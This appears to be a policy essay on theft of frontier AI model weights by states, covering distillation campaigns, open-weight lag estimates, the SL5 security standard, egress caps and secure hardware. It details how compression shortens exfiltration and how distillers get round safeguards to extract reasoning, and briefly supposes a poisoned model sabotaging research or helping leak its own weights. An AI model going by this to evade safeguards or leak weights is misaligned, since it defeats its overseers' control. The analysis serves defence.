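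WannaCry and NotPetya are weaker evidence that a leak would reach terrorists or lone attackers, because the main suspects in both cases are themselves states. In a more recent case, a kit for breaking into iPhones went from commercial surveillance to ordinary crime in ten months. The kit, Coruna, combines 23 exploits. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that Google's researchers first saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by December it had turned up on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) describes its last known users as financially motivated.

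Tools can also spread because someone sells them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Peter Williams spent three years stealing at least eight exploit components that his employer was supposed to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to various customers, including the Russian government. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison and had to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. An official with a copy of a stolen model could also be tempted to sell it.

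The comparison between model weights and hacking tools is least convincing on the hardware needed to run them. WannaCry was a 3.64-megabyte file that ran on an ordinary computer. The example model is about 800,000 times larger and needs a small cluster of expensive chips, so a lone attacker who downloaded it probably couldn't use it.

An attacker would not have to run the stolen model personally. One criminal group with enough servers, or with stolen access to someone else's, could run it and sell access to thousands of customers. Criminals already sell access to AI services through stolen accounts and keys. There is also demand for models that the public can't get. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but someone like this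 would be an obvious customer for a stolen copy.

Exploits and models also lose their value in different ways. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so it stopped working on any computer whose owner installed Microsoft's fix. No software update would disable a leaked model, because attackers could use it to find new flaws after defenders fixed the ones it had already found. The advantage it gave attackers would shrink only as defences improved and better models became available to everyone.

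A state would have good reasons to guard its stolen copy. Publishing it would arm the state's enemies and could expose the theft, since developers can train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. These reasons make deliberate publication unlikely, but they do less to prevent leaks by insiders or theft by another intelligence service.

The risk from leaks grows with the number of copies and how long they exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has a 5% chance each year of losing control of a stolen model. Its chance of losing control within three years is about 14%. If three states each hold a copy and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control in that time is about 37%. A leak in the first year would be the most dangerous, because by the third year criminals may be able to download a model that is just as good. A government that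 chose to sell access could give criminals the model within weeks of the theft.

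## Comparing theft with other routes to the same capability

Stealing a model helps a state only to the extent that it couldn't get the same capability another way. It could instead train a model on the other model's answers, buy access under a false name, download an open-weight model or develop its own. Developers who were behind have so far tended to catch up with any given model eventually, so theft mainly lets a state have the capability sooner.

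### Counting the gain in months

A developer's lead over a state is the time between when the developer finishes a model and when the state would have an equally capable one without stealing. If the lead is four months and the state copies the weights one month after the developer finishes, the theft gives the state that capability three months sooner.

The value of those months depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and equals roughly 2 points a month. The table compares that rate with a hypothetical one twice as high, assuming the theft happens one month after the developer finishes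 the model.

| Lead | Speed of progress | Time gained by theft | Advantage over the state's own best model on the day of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 points a month | 3 months | 6 points |
| 12 months | 2 points a month | 11 months | 22 points |
| 4 months | 4 points a month | 3 months | 12 points |
| 12 months | 4 points a month | 11 months | 44 points |

A state gains most from theft when it is far behind, and any lead matters more when progress is fast. The advantage also shrinks as the state's own models improve. In the first row, they match the stolen model after three months, and from then on the stolen copy adds little unless the state has used it to speed up its research.

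Most published estimates of how long others take to match a model count from its release, so they understate the value of theft. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders could not buy answers from it, but a thief with access to the right part of Anthropic's network could have copied it. If a developer holds a model back for three months, a thief who copies it on completion gains three months more than the published lag suggests.

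### Copying a model through its answers

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. In one small case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can keep training on it.

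Companies do this on a much larger scale. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortened the time needed to build a frontier model.

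The agencies also said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker accusation than saying the government ordered the campaigns. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

The advisory gives little of the evidence behind its conclusions, and at least one detail looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

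In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. By September, it had attributed a single campaign about nine times as large to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and Alibaba turned the results into training material for its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool.

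Anthropic competes with these companies and wants governments to restrict distillation, so it has an interest in these numbers being large. But it can count the exchanges on its own servers better than anyone else. Tracing them to a particular company is harder, though Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions.

Chinese officials dispute the American accusations more than they dispute the use of distillation. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. China's commerce ministry said publicly that month that the American charges had no factual basis and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also pointed out that Chinese models come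 out very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy.

A short gap between two models' releases is weak evidence that the later one wasn't trained on the earlier one's answers. According to the three agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If the agencies are right, a company can use a rival's new model in the last stage of its own training and release the result about five weeks after the rival's launch.

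How much of China's progress depends on distillation matters more for judging theft than whether distillation is legitimate. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on a recent Z.ai model, says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai, which has built this line of models since 2021, is very good at its work. Both sides could be partly right, since it takes skill to get much out of distilled answers. Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead considerably if the official is right, but by less if the two people familiar with the developers are right.

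### What distillation leaves behind

A distilled model is trained to resemble another model, so its capabilities depend on the answers its maker collected and the model its maker started with. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A thief gets everything in the weights, including skills a distiller might not think to ask about, and needs only enough chips to run the model. A thief can also read all of the model's reasoning, while a distiller usually has to work from a summary or trick the model into revealing more. In one case, a company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

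Distillers also need access to the model they want to copy. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Even when a model is public, filters can stop distillers from copying particular skills. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up after the filters spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

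These filters do not reliably keep dangerous abilities out of a distilled model. Anthropic found in experiments that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that foreign developers can pass these unprotected abilities on to military and intelligence services. The main cyberwarfare group of China's army has itself distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to Reuters findings summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026).

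A state that only wants a model's answers doesn't have to train a model. Resellers in China give customers access to Claude through accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards. Anthropic found about 35 research projects in 30 days of traffic from what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. In about an hour, one reseller's customer used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters let it through because the research could serve legitimate purposes.

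A state that buys access to a model still faces the developer's filters and leaves the developer a record of its use. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's army, loaded surveillance data on one person into what looked like Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests to Claude, so Anthropic saw them. A military that wants help with secret work therefore has good reason to run its own copy of a model, which a state can get without theft.

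### Waiting for a model to download

A state with enough chips can run the best open-weight model, so it need not be further behind the frontier than that model is. China may be closer, because its companies may have better models than the ones they publish.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Government testers have made others, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

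| Date | Estimate by | Measure | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

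A fair reading of the estimates is that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones overall and about half a year behind in hacking. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally training on text that includes the answers. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored almost as well as Mythos Preview on a public set of difficult science questions (91.4% against 92.9%), but about half as well on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (41.7% against 80.1%).

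UK AISI thinks the cyber gap has narrowed, because it measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's later figure is slightly longer, but Epoch used different tests and a different model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Single results can also mislead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known security flaws. Epoch's broader index still put GLM-5.3 half a year behind.

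There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions to see whether it would answer and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. The close scores on general science questions are weak evidence that open-weight models are not unusually far behind in biology. But answering exam questions is very different from guiding laboratory work, and the overall lag is only a proxy for the lag in biology.

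A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Moonshot's new model with the strongest American ones. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to write attacks. The strongest models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 did complete an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models.

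The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says these results lend some support to the allegations of distillation. Copying may well capture a model's everyday skills better than its rarest ones, but Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking skills.

Such differences make the length of the lead a crude measure of danger. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the UK institute's hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra did in every run it finished. A state that stole Astra would gain a lead of a few months, during which it could carry out attacks that no downloadable model could. If the stolen and downloadable models could both carry out those attacks, or neither could, the same lead would matter much less.

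Open-weight models can already do some of the work a state might steal a model to do. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A state would gain little by stealing a better model for this kind of work.

The supply of such models depends on companies choosing to publish them. Axios reported in August 2026 that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, although by October Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model. Moonshot excluded hacking data from a later Kimi model, as described earlier. If more companies did the same, governments other than China's would wait longer for such a model to download. China's government could still ask its own companies for whatever they hadn't published.

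### Training a model at home

Independent development is the slowest route for most states, but it is the only one that can take a state past the frontier. A distilled or downloaded model is usually less capable than the best closed models when the state obtains it, and a stolen model can at most match them.

Chips are the main limit for China, for the reasons given earlier, but its developers also need data and years of experience. Z.ai, for example, was founded in 2019 and has been releasing language models since 2021. Distillation makes up for some of what a company lacks, but the Shanghai researchers cautioned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave Chinese developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. A country without an AI industry would have to start where Z.ai did years ago, with less time and probably fewer chips, so its realistic alternative to theft is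 to download an openly released model.

A state such as North Korea gains less from stealing a frontier model if it can later download one. It would need years to build such a model itself, but theft might save it only half a year compared with waiting for a Chinese company to publish one.

### If rivals catch up within months

Someone defending the tractability claim can argue that the short lag makes theft less important. If a state could download an equally good hacking model six or seven months after the original is completed, stealing the original one month after completion gives the state that capability only five or six months sooner. The extra danger lasts only for that time, and possibly less if the state's own companies have better models than they publish.

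This defence reduces the value of access controls as much as it reduces the harm of theft, because the months a state gains by stealing a model are largely months during which the controls would otherwise have kept the model from it. If five months are too short to worry about, the controls were not achieving much against that state. The premise that developers control every copy applies to any model capable enough to enable a catastrophe, whoever built it, so it becomes false once a company publishes the weights of such a model, even if no state steals anything.

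In a hypothetical example, a closed model becomes capable of a new kind of attack in January. A state steals it in February, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in July. From February to July, the theft adds one dangerous user. From July, any group with suitable hardware can use the capability, which is probably the larger problem if small groups would want to make such an attack.

Hardware requirements give defenders some extra time. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. A lone attacker with a home computer may therefore have to wait longer than a criminal group that can rent servers, but a year is still a short time if nothing else changes.

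On this reading, access controls can delay catastrophic misuse but cannot keep it low indefinitely, so the tractability claim depends on what defenders do with the delay. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. This could work fairly well for hacking, since a company can find and fix a particular flaw within months. It is less promising for biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years. Defenders also have to start again with each new model, and faster progress gives them more to prepare for in the same time.

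### If developers close the other routes

Developers are trying to make the lag longer. Anthropic looks for signs that groups of accounts belong to the same organisation so that it can ban them together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new programming accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. The three US agencies advise developers to share information about suspicious traffic and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make those answers less useful for training.

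Another defence targets the short comments an AI agent writes between steps of a task, which are useful for training because they show how it works through a problem. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a smaller model replaces many of these comments with shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts with and without such changes. The defences clearly reduced what the models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

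Blocking most distillation traffic may not prevent a successful attack. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and noticeably improves the new model's dangerous abilities. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9% of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, about 151,000 would still have got through. A transcript can contain several exchanges, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a determined company could probably still have collected enough transcripts.

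If these defences worked, theft would become more valuable. Suppose they and tighter identity checks lengthened a state's wait from six months to twelve. Stealing a model one month after it is finished would then gain the state eleven months instead of five. Anthropic expects this effect, as noted earlier.

So far, the substitution we can observe has been milder than theft. When Fable's filters hindered Z.ai, its staff switched to models with weaker safeguards, including one from another company, which was much easier than organising a theft. As long as one leading developer is easy to distil, the others' defences mostly shift distillation to that developer. Theft becomes the obvious next step only when all the leading developers have prevented distillation and open-weight models have fallen well behind. Even then, a company that loses access may not be able to steal weights itself and would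 need help from its government, which might have other priorities for its intelligence services.

Closing the other routes would support the tractability claim for criminals and terrorists, who would have to wait longer for a dangerous model. It would also make the claim depend more heavily on the security of the weights, because a state that stole them could have the capability almost a year before anyone else outside the developer. A company that improved its identity checks and distillation defences but left its weights at SL3 would give states more reason to steal the weights.

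A defender of access controls can't fully rely on both the claim that theft is harmless because everyone will have the capability in a few months and the claim that the controls can keep it from dangerous people for years. If the controls can keep it from them for that long, stealing it is very valuable. The late-2026 evidence is closer to the first claim, because open-weight models are only months behind and the defences against distillation are new and incomplete. Theft would now give most states the capability months earlier, though those months could matter if the stolen model can do something that no open-weight model can.

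## Securing weights against a state

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a plan for keeping model weights from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. The task force wants developers to have the buildings, hardware and staff by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that a model needs it.

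OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to the document, though it cautions that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The task force's other participants include data-centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

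### A government catalogue with the blanks filled in

The standard extends SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The catalogue leaves many details to each organisation. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose the actions. For this control, the task force tells developers to concentrate on operations involving the weights and the keys that protect them, and requires at least one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian.

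A security team that already follows the catalogue therefore only has to learn what SL5 changes. NIST is also preparing its own AI additions to the catalogue. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that developers currently either treat AI infrastructure like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, so a shared standard would be useful.

The draft has 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The task force began with the controls that take years to prepare. A developer can tighten its login rules in an afternoon, but it can't easily shield a finished building against eavesdropping. It also can't add new memory protection to a chip already in production, so chip makers have to know what developers need before finishing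 a design.

The task force mainly has in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. It expects such a company's best models to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. This assumption is important because the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, so models running on it couldn't serve customers.

### What the main controls would stop

Within this isolated network, the weights would stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single site and contain only the systems that have to read the weights, such as those that train or run the model.

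| Control | What the developer has to do | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software only | Test and digitally sign all code before it runs in an enclave, and ban interactive programming there | An intruder or employee running their own program next to the weights |
| Two-person rule | Keep two custodians present in secure areas, and have two people approve sensitive operations on the weights | A single employee whom a foreign service has bribed or blackmailed |
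| Chip isolation | Use AI chips that can refuse the host computer access to their memory | An attacker who has taken over the host computer |
| Double encryption | Put two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites | A hidden flaw or back door in one maker's device |
| Shielded racks | Enclose the computers so that radio signals leave at a ten-billionth of their power | An eavesdropper who reconstructs data from the computers' emissions |

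Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits one of the custodians. She would enter the secure area through a pair of interlocking doors, without a phone and with a second custodian. She couldn't write and run a program in the enclave. She might hide harmful code in a routine software update, but the update would have to pass the company's tests, and the code would then have to get the weights out past a limit on outgoing data.

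Each of these obstacles can fail. Testers can miss a well-hidden flaw, and two recruits could cover for each other, which is why NIST suggests rotating the people who work in pairs. The task force is least confident about people. It wants staff to fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company to screen them again every 13 to 18 months. But a company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The task force lists as an open question whether such vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without government help.

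The draft lets a developer's own security chief certify that a building meets the requirements. The task force is also unsure whether this would give much assurance compared with government accreditation.

### How long a theft would take

The egress limit, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the enclave, is there in case all the other defenses fail. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte per second, a complete copy takes about 23 days to leave, so the company has that long to notice. Compression can eliminate most of that time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief might shrink a model's weights about sixteenfold and still have a working model. The same two terabytes would then leave in about a day and a half.

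| Cap on outgoing data | Full-size copy | Copy compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 1.4 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 14 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 145 days |

To make the theft take 23 days again, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 63 kilobytes per second. The longer a theft takes, the more likely the security team is to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that the team has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. A thief who needs 23 days then has about a 30% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with about 93% for one who needs a day and a half.

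The sixteenfold ratio comes from a very small model with 1.5 billion weights. Its weights were compressed from 16 bits each to 1.15, which is closer to fourteenfold. The restored copy scored 54.9% on a standard exam of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights lost more, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% after only sevenfold compression, though the team put much less effort into restoring it.

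Brown and colleagues think that larger models may be easier to compress. Their evidence is that the numbers in a 70-billion-weight model stayed very close to the originals after compression, but they didn't test how well the compressed model worked. Developers may already store their weights at 8 bits each, which would leave less room for compression and lengthen the day and a half to a little over three days. We don't know the compression ratio for a frontier model, but a developer choosing a cap would be unwise to assume that compression won't work.

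A very low cap limits how many people can use the model. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. A cap of one megabyte per second would support about 2.9 million such users, and a cap of 63 kilobytes per second about 180,000. A service with 100 million users sends out around three terabytes of text a day, which is more than the size of the whole model. Its developer would need about 35 enclaves, each capped at one megabyte per second and each holding another copy of the model to guard.

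Internal research could also reach the cap. If 10,000 AI models doing research each wrote 50 tokens per second, at four bytes a token, they would produce two megabytes per second. The task force suggests removing the models' reasoning before their answers leave the enclave. If reasoning made up 90% of the text, the remaining 0.2 megabytes per second would fit under a cap of one megabyte per second but not under one of 100 kilobytes per second. The draft sets no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

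### Three defences for the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the model that might help. The first, extra training to make the weights harder to compress, made the compressed file only 3 to 10% larger, so a theft that took a day and a half would take at most a few hours longer.

In the second defence, the server regularly changes the weights without affecting the model's answers, so pieces that a thief copied on different days would not fit together. The team found that a thief could reverse the changes for a single layer of a small model with little effort. Recovering an entire model seemed much harder, so this defence might still slow a thief down.

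The third was a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy of them. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. The team could still read the code after further training of the kind a thief might do, but didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most attractive of the three because it takes little compute and is fairly robust.

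A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the developer needs the stolen weights to read it. It would help trace a copy that someone had published or sold, but not one that a state kept in a closed facility.

### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

A more ambitious approach is to build hardware that can run the model but cannot output the weights. The closest thing on sale today is confidential computing, which is meant to protect data while a chip processes it, but the protection on current AI chips is incomplete. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's version controls which programs may read the chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone with physical access to the chip and the right instruments might still read them. The protection also adds about 10 to 20% to response times, and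 most AI services run without it.

Jain and colleagues propose software that scatters the weights around the chip's memory, so that a raw copy of the memory looks jumbled. It hardly slows the model down. They say they aim to make theft harder, and that the method fails against an attacker who has taken over the operating system of the machine running the model, which a state might well do.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a much stronger protection called a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. It receives questions and returns answers through a very limited interface, with no command for reading the weights. The chip writes the weights once into a separate part of its memory, and fixed circuits connect that part to the one that handles questions and answers. If someone tried to open the device,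 it could erase itself.

The module's main advantage is simplicity. Today's protected systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and would support only the few instructions needed to run a model. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

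Nobody has built a complete tamper-resistant module that would protect weights against a state. Firms that work on tamper resistance estimate that this level of protection would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years from production. The module also wouldn't prevent distillation, so a state could still make an imitation of the model.

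### What it would cost

The standard doesn't estimate a total price, but part of the cost can be worked out. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a secure module should slow a model by less than 10%. A 10% loss across 100,000 chips would be like losing 10,000 of them, worth $300 million at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. The shielded buildings, guards and spare equipment would add to that.

Developers may worry more about the lost time than the money. Researchers usually try an idea on the model as soon as they have it, but in an enclave they would first have to submit their code for testing and signing. They could still experiment freely in the wider SL5 network, but without direct access to the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, argued in a talk that the strict separation of projects usual in secret government work would reduce AI companies' productivity too much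 (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

The standard would also limit where developers can train models and where their engineers can work. It forbids network connections between enclaves, so any data above the transfer cap has to be moved on encrypted drives. Training one model across several data centres requires them to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, and the task force admits that such training may become impossible. Thiergart doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to data centres in the desert, but the standard does allow secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, with no wireless devices and, where safety rules permit, no windows.

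Securing weights against a state may also limit whom a company can employ. A large share of the technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and Thiergart considers them too valuable to lose. She also thinks US security clearances take too long for the industry. Staff with the most access would face restrictions on what they could do after leaving the company. Some good researchers would probably prefer a competitor without these requirements, which is one reason a company might hesitate to be the first to adopt them.

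### Whether a file in use can be protected

Gekker and colleagues think companies could reach SL4 by themselves in two to three years, but would need at least five years and help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Five years from 2026 is 2031, two or three years after the task force's target, so the target is ambitious even by the standards of people who believe SL5 is possible.

Some security specialists doubt that weights can be secured against a state at all. In an online exchange about plans for AI safety, one participant wanted "state-proof" protection before AI made research ten times faster. He defined this as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years, and thought it roughly matched SL5. The other participant, who had worked in formal security, didn't think anyone could reasonably expect to protect a file in use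 for that long against such an attacker.

The definition is useful because it allows for protection to fail. If a developer has an 80 to 90% chance of stopping one state's attempt over two years, its chance of stopping separate attempts by two states is 64 to 81%. But a developer may not need to protect each model for two years. If rivals catch up in about six months, the developer mainly needs to keep the weights safe for those months. At a constant risk, its chance of stopping one state for that long is about 95 to 97%.

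Nobody has tested whether SL5 would reach these figures, and RAND's definition of the level was more cautious. The sceptic's stronger point was that, in his experience, organisations ask for high assurance, refuse the one measure that would provide it, and then put in something much weaker and call it equivalent. He predicted that the isolated network alone would make AI companies refuse SL5.

The task force has answered part of this objection by designing SL5 for models that a company uses internally. This makes an isolated network more realistic, but it leaves out the weights of models in everyday public use, which the sceptic was asking about. Thiergart said it was an open question whether a company could keep running a model at all under SL5. So a developer that wants to sell access to its most dangerous model probably can't fully protect it in the next few years. It could sell a weaker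 model and keep the strongest one isolated, but it would lose revenue.

The sceptic thought it might be better to prepare for the period after a theft. He didn't expect companies to do that either, since they would first have to accept that their defences were likely to fail.

### AI on both sides

In May 2025 Thiergart called the use of OpenAI's o3 model to find one unknown flaw in Linux a milestone. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the UK's hardest practice network on every attempt. A security plan for 2029 has to assume that attackers will have even better models.

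The same models can search a developer's own software for flaws, and the defender has some advantages. It has the source code, it can use its best model before anyone else can, and each fix is permanent. But it still has to find nearly all the flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has 20 serious flaws and the defender has a 95% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all of them is about 36%, or 77% if there are only five.

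This is a good reason to keep the enclaves as simple as possible. Thiergart recommends radically reducing the complexity of the systems that handle the weights, and the secure module follows the same idea. In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers in small systems that rarely change. But most of a developer's software is large and changes often, and AI now writes much of it. Gekker and colleagues report that about half of Google's new code came from AI by early 2026, and they cite evidence that AI-written code is often insecure.

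AI does little to block the other routes to the weights. Even if it found every flaw in the software, a state could still bribe two custodians or tamper with equipment at the factory. AI may also open a new route, because a state could plant misleading material in the data a developer collects for training. A model trained on that material might later sabotage research or help leak its own weights. Under the SL5 draft, developers would keep all outside data in a separate area until they had screened it. But the task force concedes that the best screening available today would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

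### State help and legal duties

Companies have too little reason to pay for SL5 themselves, because a developer bears the whole cost of better protection while much of the benefit goes to people whom misuse of a stolen model would harm. Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to share the cost. They also point out that some of the work needs a government's powers. Intelligence agencies can warn a company that a foreign service is trying to recruit its staff, and they can test its defences with methods that private testers don't have. The US Department of Energy already runs secure sites for nuclear work, which could serve as a template for AI data centres or even host them.

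These recommendations draw on the opinions of more than 20 experts. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. That is a reason to be cautious about how much testing the paper recommends, but it doesn't affect the argument that only governments can do counterintelligence.

IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 quickly. Thiergart suggested rewards for companies that improve their security, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. These rewards would partly make up for the delay and expense of better security, and companies would find them easier to accept than a new legal duty. Requirements would apply to everyone, so a careful developer wouldn't lose ground to a careless one. But in a later study of the government's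 role, RAND warns that overly strict security rules could hold back innovation.

The law so far requires little. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California authorities within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service might have no duty to report it under this law.

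Amodei proposed stronger legislation in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to carry out risk assessments and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. If the evaluators' job included security, they could check things that outsiders can't see now, such as whether staff follow the two-person rule. Amodei would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give them time to improve their protection, though less than the six months the task force allows for switching to SL5.

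### Threatening the thief

A government could also try to deter other states from stealing weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted put a national deterrence strategy among their ten most important priorities. Under this strategy, the United States would decide in advance how it might respond to a theft, for example with economic sanctions, and would keep most of the details secret. Its public statement would be shorter and vaguer, so that other states would expect consequences but couldn't calculate them exactly.

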